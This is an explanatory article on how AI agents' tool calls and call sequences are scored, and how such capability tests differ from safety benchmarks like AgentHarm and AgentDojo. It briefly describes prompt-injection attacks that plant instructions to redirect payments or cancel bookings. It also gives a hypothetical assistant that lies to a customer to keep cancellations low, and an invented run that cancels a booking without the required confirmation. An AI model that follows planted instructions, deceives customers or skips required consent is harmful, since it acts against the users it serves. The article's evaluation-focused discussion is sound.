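# Tool-selection and trajectory tests for AI agents, and how they differ from safety tests

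## Agents, tools and the parts of a test

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until the job is finished or something stops it. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a money transfer. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and operate websites. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can have effects that last after the conversation ends. An agent that gets an airline's rules wrong may cancel somebody's flight, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would.

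Researchers test agents for both capability and safety. A capability test gives the agent a legitimate task and checks whether it picks the right tools, fills in their inputs correctly and completes the task. A safety test checks how the agent behaves when it could do harm. In adversarial safety tests, a user or an outsider tries to get the agent to cause harm. Other safety tests have no attacker, but make breaking a rule the easiest way to finish the task.

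In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) classify tool use and planning as capabilities and put safety in a separate category. They compare testing a bare model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. The parts of an agent other than the model matter a good deal when interpreting both capability and safety scores.

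### The loop and the tools

At the start of a run, software combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools into a text for the model. If the model replies with an ordinary message, the software passes it to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on steps, time or length. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) used little more than this "simple while loop" to run their agents in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful requests.

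The model does not normally see the code inside a tool, only a description of it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a specification for offering tools to language models, that description includes a name, an explanation in ordinary language and an input schema, meaning a machine-readable list of the inputs that the tool expects and their types. For an airline's cancellation tool it might amount to this:

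```
name:          cancel_reservation
description:   Cancel a whole reservation.
input schema:  reservation_id (text, required), for example "JK9O19"
```

Software can check a call against the schema and catch a missing reservation number, but the schema doesn't show whether JK9O19 is the booking the customer meant or whether the agent should cancel a booking at all. Mohammadi and colleagues break a call down into several decisions: whether to use a tool, which one, which inputs it needs and what values to give them. An agent can get any of these wrong while getting the others right. It can also recover from a failed call. If a date has the wrong format, for example, the protocol lets the tool return an error message that the model can use to try again, so a good run may contain a few bad calls.

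Rules about when to use a tool are often in the operator's instructions rather than in the tool itself. Under the protocol's guidance, applications should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, but this is only a recommendation to the application's builder. If the builder leaves out the confirmation step and the tool has no check of its own, whether the user is asked depends on the model.

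### One request to an airline assistant

The following case is invented, and adapts an example that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) give in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A customer wants to change reservation JK9O19 and, if that is impossible, to cancel it. The assistant's instructions contain three relevant rules:

- Customers cannot change a booking on this fare.
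- They can cancel it within 24 hours of booking.
- Before any cancellation, the assistant must tell the customer what it is about to do and get an explicit yes.

The customer bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago. The assistant's tools include two that only read the database, get_reservation_details and get_user_details, and one that changes it, cancel_reservation. The cancellation tool does not check the rules, and it works whether or not the customer has agreed.

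Whoever writes the test also writes down a sequence of calls that solves the task. This is the reference trajectory. The agent under test then produces a run of its own:

| Call | Reference trajectory | Recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_reservation_details | get_reservation_details |
| 2 | cancel_reservation | get_user_details |
| 3 | (none) | cancel_reservation |

In the recorded run the agent never asks the customer to confirm.

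The table shows only the calls. The full trajectory of a run also includes the messages, the inputs to each call and the results, all in order. The end state is the condition of the database, files or website when the run stops, here a database with JK9O19 marked as cancelled. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between trajectory and end state with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

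A scorer marks the agent's trajectory, the end state or both. It may be code, a person or another language model (a model judge). Anthropic's guide describes the trade-offs between them. Code is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but tends to reject valid solutions that its author did not foresee. A model judge handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary and need calibrating against human ones. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but are slow and expensive. Agents also vary from run to run, so testers usually give them the same task several times.

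Different scorers will produce different results for the recorded run above, even though the agent, the customer and the three calls are the same.

### The harness

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and runs the loop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list what it controls: what the model reads, how to interpret its output, what happens after a failed call, what to cut when the record grows too long, and when to stop. Scores are normally published under the model's name alone, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they belong to the model and harness jointly. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. By comparison, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the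 first harness.

They also claim that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. This stronger claim looks shakier. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such comparisons run each combination only once, when an unchanged agent can score several points higher or lower on a second attempt. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changes. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. No harness led across the models, but some pairings differed. One harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led one of them by 14 points with another model.

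Evidence from customer-service tasks is similar but more limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a trial on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which GPT-4o solved ten tasks in its best harness and six in its worst. In the same trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a rerun with the same setup. The four-task gap between harnesses is larger than the two-task gap between runs, but 15 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

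A score describes a model in a particular harness, and a gap of a few points between two harnesses means little until somebody has rerun both. The same is probably true of safety scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues used only their plain loop, and noted that more elaborate scaffolding or prompting might make an agent more robust as well as more capable.

### Where the two kinds of test differ

The first difference is who sets the goal and whether it is malicious. In a capability test, the user sets a legitimate goal. The user also sets the goal in AgentHarm, but it is openly malicious, as in one task that tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two goals at once. The user wants something harmless, such as paying a bill, while an attacker has planted an instruction (a prompt injection)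 in material the agent will read during the task, for instance to send money to the attacker's account. In the airline example, AgentHarm's user would ask the assistant to cancel a stranger's booking out of spite, whereas AgentDojo's attacker would hide that request in the remarks field of an innocent customer's reservation.

A related matter is whether anyone is working against the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues observed in 2024 that existing agent benchmarks contained no explicit attacks. A simulated customer may be vague or change her mind, but she wants the agent to succeed. On the safety side an opponent is common without being universal. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 safety benchmarks by the source of the pressure:

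| Source of the pressure | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Malicious content in the agent's surroundings | 13 |
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Incentives or task structure, with no explicit adversary | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for harm | 4 |

Only 17 of the 40 therefore have a malicious user or planted content. The incentive-based benchmarks test how an agent behaves when causing harm would help it meet a goal. Suppose the airline told its assistant to keep cancellations low. Nobody would be attacking the assistant, but it could meet the target by falsely telling the customer that she has no right to cancel.

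An agent passes a capability test by achieving a specified result, but it usually passes a safety test by avoiding one. AgentDojo checks for both in the same run, with one function that inspects the environment for the user's task and another that inspects it for the attacker's, so an agent can complete both tasks. Results from the second check are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved, and a low rate is good. A low main score is also good on AgentHarm, because its tasks are crimes. The score comes from checks like those in a capability test, such as whether the agent called the right functions in the right order and wrote to the right address. A separate judge records whether the agent refused.

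Finally, tests differ in whether an agent can pass by doing nothing. Doing nothing generally fails a capability test, except on tasks where the correct response is to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. In a safety test that counts only harm, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and so does one that crashes at the first step. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measure only safety, so their scores don't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. The true number may be slightly lower, because the 24 include AgentHarm, for which Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful task. These counterparts reveal when an agent refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For example, the counterpart to the forged passport task is to email the consular office about a lost passport.

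Several newer benchmarks build this into the score. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests agents over several turns of work on shared files, uses

SAS = BSS × max(BAC − UAC, 0)

where BSS is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed correctly, BAC the share of harmless tasks in which it changed the file at all, and UAC the share of risky tasks in which it made the unsafe change. An idle agent has a BSS of zero, and therefore scores zero however little harm it does. *Trust No Tool* (2026) gets to the same place by subtraction. Its score starts from the average of two rates, malicious calls blocked and normal calls accepted, then deducts the rate of normal calls rejected and a weighted rate of malicious calls accepted, with a floor at zero. An agent that rejects everything starts at one half, loses a full point for the normal calls it turned away and ends on the floor.

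Harmless tasks expose refusal, but an agent that tries and fails is harder to score. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, leaves out every run in which the agent was too weak to reach the planted instruction. If 40 of 100 attacked runs are left out for this reason and the agent acts on the instruction in 15 of the others, the attack success rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Counting all 100 runs would give 15%. The test also counts an attack as successful once the agent takes a critical step towards the harm, even if it gets stuck afterwards. AgentDojo requires the attacker's goal to be met in full. Debenedetti and colleagues found that models which did poorly on AgentDojo's user tasks often failed the attacker's task too, even when the injection led them to attempt it.

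## Scoring a single tool call

The smallest thing a capability test can score is one tool call, which involves deciding whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what inputs to give it. The best-known test of these decisions is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at UC Berkeley maintain. "Function calling" is another name for tool use.

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the field had no standard test before theirs because it is hard to tell when a call is valid and hard to collect enough varied real-world functions. To address the first problem, they look mainly at how the model writes a call, without running the tool. The benchmark can therefore cover thousands of functions without keeping thousands of services available.

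### How BFCL checks a call

One BFCL item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a public collection of AI tests, concerns a loaded die. The user explains that it lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, with three required inputs: the number of trials (n, an integer), the number of successes (k, an integer) and the probability of success (p, a decimal). The correct call is:

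```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

BFCL's scorer parses the model's reply into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that holds the function's name, each input and each value as separate parts. Differences in spacing and punctuation between two ways of writing the same call disappear at this stage. The scorer then compares the tree with the recorded answer:

1. The function's name must match exactly, capital letters included.
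2. Every required input must be present, with no inputs that the schema doesn't define. A call without p fails.
3. Each value must have the right type. n="20" fails because the quotation marks make it text.
4. Each value must be one that the benchmark's authors listed as acceptable. A model that writes p=60 for 60% fails here.

*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes scoring rules that require the elements of a list to be in the expected order and, when a request needs several calls, fail the whole item if one call is wrong.

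*Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because no model judge adds cost or variation. But like other code-based scorers, BFCL's can reject a valid answer that nobody listed in advance. Suppose the model calls the die function with n=20, k=15 and p=0.4, which gives the chance of exactly 15 rolls other than six. This is the same event as exactly five sixes, so the probability is the same, about 0.13%, but the syntax-tree check would reject the call. For some items, including this one, BFCL also has a check that runs the call and looks at the result, which could accept it.

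The original categories differ in which tools the model gets and how many calls it should make, which partly separates the three decisions. The item counts below are from *BFCL-v4*, in the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit that runs the benchmark.

| Category | Tools on offer | Right answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One call | 550 |
| Multiple | Several | One call | 200 |
| Parallel | One | Several calls | 200 |
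| Parallel multiple | Several | Several calls | 200 |
| Irrelevance | None that fits | No call | 240 |

A model can't pick the wrong tool in the simple category, so most failures there involve the inputs. The irrelevance category tests only whether the model calls a tool at all. In one item, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, and the only tool calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model that calls tools too readily might put the triangle's height into the height field and invent a weight. The recorded answer is empty, so any reply without a call passes. The scorer doesn't check the arithmetic, so a model that replies "50 square metres" gets the same score as one that gives the correct 25.

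### Five answers to one request

The next example is partly invented. The request, the name of the first tool and its accepted locations are from a BFCL item and a rewording of it that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor discuss in a study described below. The other tools and the "days" input are made up. The user asks how humidity will change over the next seven days in "Miami,FL", and the model has three tools:

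```
weather.humidity_forecast(location: text, days: integer)
weather.temperature_forecast(location: text, days: integer)
weather.current_humidity(location: text)
```

The recorded answer is weather.humidity_forecast with days set to 7 and the location set to "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The last column of the table shows the result if humidity_forecast is removed from the list, leaving two tools that cannot answer the question.

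| Model's output | With all three tools | Without humidity_forecast |
|---|---|---|
| humidity_forecast(location="Miami", days=7) | Pass | Fail |
| humidity_forecast(location="Miami, FL", days=7) | Fail: value not on the list | Fail |
| humidity_forecast(location="FL", days=7) | Pass | Fail |
| temperature_forecast(location="Miami", days=7) | Fail: wrong tool | Fail |
| No call; the model replies in words | Fail: missing call | Pass |

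The scorer wrongly fails "Miami, FL", a sensible call, because that spelling isn't on the list. It also wrongly passes the call with "FL", which leaves out the city. A published percentage would not show either error.

### What later versions added

Version 2 of BFCL (August 2024) added functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source projects, which the benchmark calls "live" because they came from real users. Version 3 (September 2024) added multi-turn conversations, in which the agent may need several calls before it answers. An agent can reach the same result by different routes in these conversations, so a syntax tree is not enough to score them, and the scorer checks the state of the simulated system after each turn, as EvalScope's *bfcl v3* explains. Some of the conversations leave out a tool or a detail that the agent needs, and others bury it in a long context. Version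 4 (July 2025) added web search, memory, and tests of whether the format of tool descriptions and calls affects a model's accuracy.

The overall score in version 4 is a weighted average:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

"Agentic" means web search and memory, "non-live" means the original single-turn items that require a call, and "hallucination" means the irrelevance items, both original and user-contributed. About 71% of the benchmark's 5,106 items are single-turn, but they carry only 30% of the weight. A model that never called a tool would still get all 10 points for hallucination. Sixteen items test whether a model calls a relevant tool when it should, but they don't count towards the final score.

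EvalScope's demonstration run of the model qwen-plus shows how much the average can hide. The run used only ten items from each of the 22 subsets, so its figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about the model.

| Part of the benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 95% |
| Non-live single-turn | 85% |
| Live single-turn | 85% |
| Web search | 55% |
| Multi-turn | 37.5% |
| Memory | 17% |
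| Overall | 52% |

The 52% score doesn't show that this model wrote a correct single call 85% of the time but completed 5 of 30 memory tasks. Patil and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wide range of models. The best ones did very well on single-turn calls, but memory and long tasks remained difficult.

In a summary for general readers, they also list deciding when not to act among the things that top models get wrong. This seems inconsistent with qwen-plus's score of 95% for hallucination, but the multi-turn results may explain it. The same model solved only 3 of 20 conversations in which a tool or a required detail was missing, compared with 5 of 10 ordinary ones. It may be harder to notice halfway through a conversation that the user never gave the account number than to notice that a body-mass calculator can't measure a triangle. With so few items this is a guess, and a model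 can fail those conversations for other reasons.

### Official and unofficial scores

Some published BFCL scores don't come from the official leaderboard. The Berkeley team releases its scoring software as a package, so anyone can test a model and publish the result. According to the package's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, summary scores count any category the user didn't run as zero. The package can also score only the items a user chose to run, but the documentation warns that the result may differ from the official one.

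Other groups have rebuilt parts of BFCL. Inspect Evals supports only one subset, the simple items with a check on execution, so a model could score highly there without choosing between tools. *UniACE* (2026) tells a model judge to follow BFCL's rules strictly, but also lets it treat text and numbers as interchangeable where the meaning is the same. A call with days="7" could therefore pass in *UniACE* and fail in BFCL.

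Small settings in the harness can affect the score. Some models don't support dots in function names, and many BFCL function names contain them, so EvalScope offers a setting that converts between dots and underscores during scoring. Without such a conversion, a model could choose the right tool every time and still fail the name check. A BFCL figure in a company's launch announcement is comparable with the leaderboard only if the company used the same version, categories and settings.

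### Rewording the request and adding similar tools

BFCL's requests have fixed wording, and its lists of accepted values are written for that wording. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested what happens when either the request or the set of tools changes slightly. They took 200 single-turn BFCL items and had a language model rephrase each request without changing its meaning. One of the two researchers read 50 of the rephrasings and found no change of meaning. Separately, they kept the original wording and added tools. A language model wrote related requests, a second model wrote a tool to answer each, and a filter removed any new tool that did the same job as an original. This raised the average number of tools per item from 2.7 to 5.6.

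They then ran nine models and scored the calls with BFCL's syntax-tree check. Five of the nine show the range:

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Rewording the requests lowered scores by 7 to 17.5 percentage points, or 8% to 19% of the original score. These ranges leave out Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose printed scores duplicate GPT-4o mini's and don't match the percentage losses printed beside them. Rewording also changed the ranking, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from eighth of nine to second.

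Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor mostly blame the scorer for the errors, rather than fragility in the models. In their example, the rewording changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL", and the models copied what the user had written, but the list of accepted values didn't include it. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values of some kind. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since a wrong value would also count as a mismatch, and they don't report how many of the mismatched values were acceptable. Finding that out would require reading the failed calls.

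They suggest comparing values by meaning instead of by exact match, possibly with a model judge. That would count "Miami, FL" as correct, but it would lose some of the repeatability that makes the syntax-tree check attractive.

The losses from added tools were smaller, between 1 and 7.5 points with the same model left out. Qwen2.5-72B's loss of one point is two items out of 200 and could easily be chance. Still, every model lost something, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute these errors to the models, which chose wrong tools, made two calls where one was needed, and gave wrong or invented inputs. Asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one agent fetched the whole league table when it had a tool for looking up a single team. BFCL marks this as wrong, although the user could have read the answer off the table.

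The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these losses probably don't carry over to current ones. But better models don't fix an incomplete list of answers, which may account for a larger share of the remaining failures as models improve.

A tool's interface can change after deployment while its function stays the same, as when a supplier renames an input. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies such changes using BFCL and a set of multi-party dialogues. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over competing tools. When two tools could both do the job, a test of tool choice may therefore partly measure which one has the better-written description.

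### Choosing from a large set of tools

Six tools is a small number. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor give the example of an agent that fixes software issues and has about 1,200 GitHub tools available. With that many tools, developers usually have a search component rank them by how well they fit the request, then give the model only the descriptions of the top few. If the search misses the right tool, the model can't choose it, so it makes sense to score the search separately.

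Two measures from information retrieval are common. Recall at k is the share of the needed tools that appear among the first k results, averaged over requests. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks at how high the first correct tool comes:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

where N is the number of requests and rᵢ is the rank of the first correct tool for request i. A request for which the search never finds a correct tool contributes zero.

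In a test with three requests that need one tool each, a search might rank the right tool first for one request, third for another and eighth for the last. Two of the three tools are in the top five, so recall at 5 is 2/3, or 67%. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 1/8) / 3, or about 0.49. If the search improves so that the ranks are first, first and eighth, the mean reciprocal rank rises to 0.71 but recall at 5 stays at 67%.

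For an agent that reads all five descriptions, recall is usually the more important number, because it limits what the agent can achieve. The model can't make the right call for the third request, however well it chooses. Raising k to 8 would bring recall to 100%, but it would also add three tools to every prompt, and the experiment with added tools suggests that some models would then make more mistakes. Finding the best k requires testing the search and the model together. TRAJECT-Bench, a benchmark of whole sequences of calls, also tests agents that have to retrieve their tools first.

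### Reading a high score

A model with a high single-turn score can turn a clear request into a well-formed call with the expected values, given a short list of tools that contains the right one. This matters because an agent that can't do it will fail at almost everything else. Failures are also fairly easy to diagnose, since anyone with the model's outputs can check whether the name, the inputs or the values were wrong, as Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor did. *Judge Reliability, Propagation Cascades, and Runtime Mitigation in AgentProp-Bench* (2026) criticises BFCL and similar benchmarks for reporting a single number that can't locate a failure. The criticism is fair for the overall score but too harsh on the single-call items.

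In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as BFCL have supported confidence in tool-calling models, but that little is known about how robust those models are in conversations of several turns. Mao, one of BFCL's creators, co-wrote the paper.

A tool call can also be correctly formed but wrong to make. In the airline example, the unconfirmed call to cancel_reservation would pass a syntax-tree check because it has the right name, input and value.

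The irrelevance category rewards a model for making no call when none of its tools can do the job. It doesn't test whether the model will refuse a criminal request that its tools could carry out, which is what AgentHarm tests.

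## Comparing a sequence of calls with a reference

Most tasks take several calls, and a run can go wrong even when every call is well formed. The agent may skip a step, add a useless one or do things in the wrong order. Comparing its calls with a reference trajectory is one way to catch these errors. In the airline example, the agent called get_user_details between looking up the reservation and cancelling it, a call the reference doesn't include.

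### Six measures on the airline run

*TaskBench* (2023) treats the tools in a run as nodes and the links between them as edges, and scores nodes and edges separately. *GRAFT* (2026) gives formulas for several of the measures below. Mohammadi and colleagues classify such measures as tests of planning and use the term "tool use" only for single calls.

- Exact match is 1 if the agent called the same tools as the reference in the same order, and 0 otherwise. The extra call makes it 0.
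- Inclusion, also known as recall, is the share of the reference's tools that the agent called. It called both, so inclusion is 2/2 = 1.
- Precision is the share of the agent's tools that appear in the reference, here 2/3.
- Node F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and inclusion: 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.
- Edge F1 is the same calculation for links. If each pair of consecutive calls counts as a link, the reference has one, from the reservation lookup to the cancellation. The agent's run has two, and neither matches, so edge F1 is 0.
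- Normalised edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Deleting get_user_details is enough, so the distance is 1/3. Here a low number is good.

Four more invented runs show what each measure punishes:

| Run | Exact match | Inclusion | Precision | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edit distance |
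|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run, with the extra lookup | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cancels first, looks up the reservation afterwards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancels without any lookup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Looks up the reservation and stops | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes the reference's two calls, but for the wrong reservation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

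Exact match fails any departure from the reference, including a harmless lookup. Inclusion ignores extra calls, so an agent that called every tool it had would score 1. Precision ignores missing calls. Node F1 penalizes both extra and missing calls but ignores order, so the agent that cancels before looking gets a perfect score, while the more careful recorded run gets 0.8.

Edge F1 and edit distance do take order into account. Edge F1 penalizes short runs heavily, because this reference has only one link and one extra call breaks it. The score also depends on what counts as a link, which in TaskBench is a dependency between tools. If get_user_details and cancel_reservation both used details from the first call's result, the run would contain the reference's link plus one more, and edge F1 would be 0.67.

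The third and fourth runs get identical scores on all six measures, although one cancelled the ticket without checking it first and the other changed nothing. The last run gets perfect scores because the measures compare only the tools' names, so a benchmark that uses these measures needs a separate check on inputs. None of the measures shows that the agent in the recorded run never asked the customer to confirm.

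### TRAJECT-Bench

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *TRAJECT-Bench* using exact match, inclusion and a check on inputs. They took 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, in ten fields including travel, finance and music. They ran the tools, discarded those that returned errors, rewrote vague descriptions and removed duplicates, so that two flight-search tools wouldn't both fit the same step in a reference.

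The paper reports 5,670 requests, although its breakdown by field adds up to 5,870. The larger total includes 4,000 requests for parallel tasks, in which no call depends on another, such as finding a flight and a hotel for the same trip. The other 1,870 are for sequential tasks, in which a later call needs the output of an earlier one. For example, the agent looks up a city, uses the result to find a hotel, and uses that result to get the hotel's details. References contain from three to more than ten tools.

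For the parallel tasks, a language model first wrote the reference trajectory and then two requests to match it. Automatic checks and human reviewers went over the results. The direct request states what the user needs and the main inputs, while the indirect one only hints at them. For example, an instruction to sort hotels by review score becomes a wish for "hotels with good record". For sequential tasks, people designed the chains of tools and a language model filled in the details.

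The table shows half of the models. Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that a model judge found to match the recorded answer.

| Model | Exact match, direct | Exact match, indirect | Inclusion, indirect | Answer accuracy, indirect | Exact match, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.498 | 0.807 |
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
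| GPT5-mini | 0.817 | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.448 | 0.821 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.246 | 0.583 |

Indirect wording lowered scores far more than dependencies between calls did. Claude 4's exact-match score fell from 0.846 to 0.445 when the same tasks were worded indirectly, but was still 0.819 on sequential tasks. On indirect requests, Claude 3.7 called more than half of the right tools on average but called the exact set only 13.5% of the time.

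Failures on direct requests look different. Claude 4's inclusion was 0.855, barely above its exact match. A matched task has an inclusion of 1, so inclusion on the tasks it failed must have averaged about 0.06. When Claude 4 missed the reference, it usually called almost none of the right tools, which looks more like a run that broke down than a mix-up between two similar tools. This is an inference from averages, and the averages aren't fully consistent, since inclusion is lower than exact match in one of the retrieval experiments, which the definitions don't allow.

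Exact match also fell as the reference grew longer, most steeply between three and five tools. He and colleagues see a bottleneck there, but they may be reading too much into the drop, because exact match requires every tool to be right and small error rates compound. An agent that gets each tool right 90% of the time, independently, would match 73% of three-tool references, 59% of five-tool ones and 48% of seven-tool ones. Its steepest drop is also between three and five tools, even though it is no worse at the fifth tool than at the first. Compounding doesn't so easily explain why o4-mini and Kimi K2 collapsed beyond seven tools when Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up fairly well.

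In these tests the model saw all the tools for the relevant field. He and colleagues also tested a search component that picked 20 tools for each request. On direct requests it found 84% to 95% of the tools in the reference, depending on the search model and whether it searched one field or all ten, and Claude 4 did about as well as when it saw all the field's tools. On indirect requests it found only 46% to 59%, and Claude 4's exact match fell from 0.445 to between 0.012 and 0.033. The search components seem to match words and topics, which helps little when the request never names what the user needs.

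He and colleagues put Claude 4 in a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. With a single search at the start, it matched 3% of indirect requests. Searching again before each step raised this to 47%.

They describe four common kinds of failure:

- The agent confuses similar tools, such as Spotify's search and YouTube Music's.
- It picks a tool from the description without considering the inputs, then fills them in wrongly. Kimi K2 did this much less often.
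- It makes redundant calls. Asked about Zurich's airport, one agent also fetched the codes of every airport in the database.
- It misreads an indirect request and picks irrelevant tools.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, but some references are still hard for newer models to match. *DSABench* (2026) tests whether an agent picks the right databases for a request. Claude Opus 5's best score was 39% on a measure that appears to require the exact set of sources. In the same setup, it scored 25% on a stricter measure that also accounts for how the sources connect. Choosing databases differs from choosing tools, so these scores are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do on TRAJECT-Bench.

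### Tasks with several valid paths

The main objection to all of these measures is that a task can have more than one good solution. On indirect requests, GPT5-mini matched the reference 15.5% of the time but gave the right answer 38% of the time. So in at least 22.5% of cases, its answer was right even though its calls didn't match the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the reference more often (21.6%) but gave the right answer less often (26.3%), so the choice of measure changes which model looks better.

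A right answer doesn't prove that the agent took a valid path. The agent may have made the reference's calls plus a harmless extra one, found the information through another tool, or called the wrong tools and answered from memory. He and colleagues cite the last possibility as a reason to score trajectories. An agent can also match the reference and still answer wrongly. In the ReAct loop with all the tools for the field, Claude 4 matched 46.3% of indirect references but answered only 41.8% of the requests correctly.

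There is good evidence that alternative paths are common. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent can often make read-only calls in any order, and that an input such as the maximum number of results can vary harmlessly. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) gives the example of a request for a slide show about popular films. The agent has to create a presentation, fetch a ranking, look up details of the films and turn them into slides. It can create the presentation at any point before adding the slides. The benchmark's software finds five acceptable paths for this task.

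Some tools can be swapped for others as well as reordered. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) recorded which tools could replace each other in 1,845 tasks on live servers. The tasks had 4,651 points that required the effect of some tool, or about 2.5 per task. Of these points, 15.5% accepted two or more tools, and one accepted twelve. If the points that accepted several tools were spread evenly, roughly a third of tasks would have at least one. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked whether the lists of substitutes were complete.

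Some references are also rather arbitrary. In one seven-call chain in TRAJECT-Bench, the agent is expected to find a learning resource on diversity, a person connected with it, and that person's TED talks. It then looks up a term from a talk's title in a slang dictionary, translates it into Turkish, looks up the Turkish meaning in the same dictionary, and finds more resources on diversity. Unless the request specifies these steps, an agent that took another route would hardly be making a mistake. The confusion between Spotify and YouTube Music is similar if the user didn't care which service the agent searched.

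*DynSTEER* (2026) concludes that matching against a single path inherently penalises legitimate strategies. It is harder to establish how often this happens. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared official verdicts on agents' runs with those of human experts. It lists "trajectory lock-in" among the reasons scorers went wrong, but doesn't give a separate count for it.

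The objection probably doesn't overturn TRAJECT-Bench's main result. When Claude 4 went from direct to indirect requests, its answer accuracy fell by 39 points, almost as much as its exact match (40 points). If it had mostly been finding other good sequences of calls, its answer accuracy should have fallen less. For GPT5-mini, however, exact match fell by 66 points and answer accuracy by 45, so exact match seems to overstate how much worse it did. Answer accuracy isn't fully independent of the reference either, because the recorded answers summarise what the reference's calls returned. An agent that checked hotel prices on another site could report different prices and be marked wrong.

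### Accepting more than one path

The most direct remedy is to list every acceptable path. For Multi-Mission Tool Bench, people mark which tools depend on which, and software generates all the orders those dependencies allow. During a run, the scorer removes each path that the agent's calls no longer match. CORE, a 2025 benchmark that *DetourBench* (2026) describes, stores hand-checked acceptable paths as an automaton, which defines which calls may follow which. This lets it also score calls that are out of order, wasted or harmful.

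Reference paths are hard to check. Five lookups that don't depend on each other can occur in 120 different orders, so software has to write out the list. A person who misses a dependency or invents one gets many paths wrong. Writing paths by hand also doesn't prove that no shorter path exists. DetourBench gets its references from a search that does prove this, but the environment has to be simple enough for software to search.

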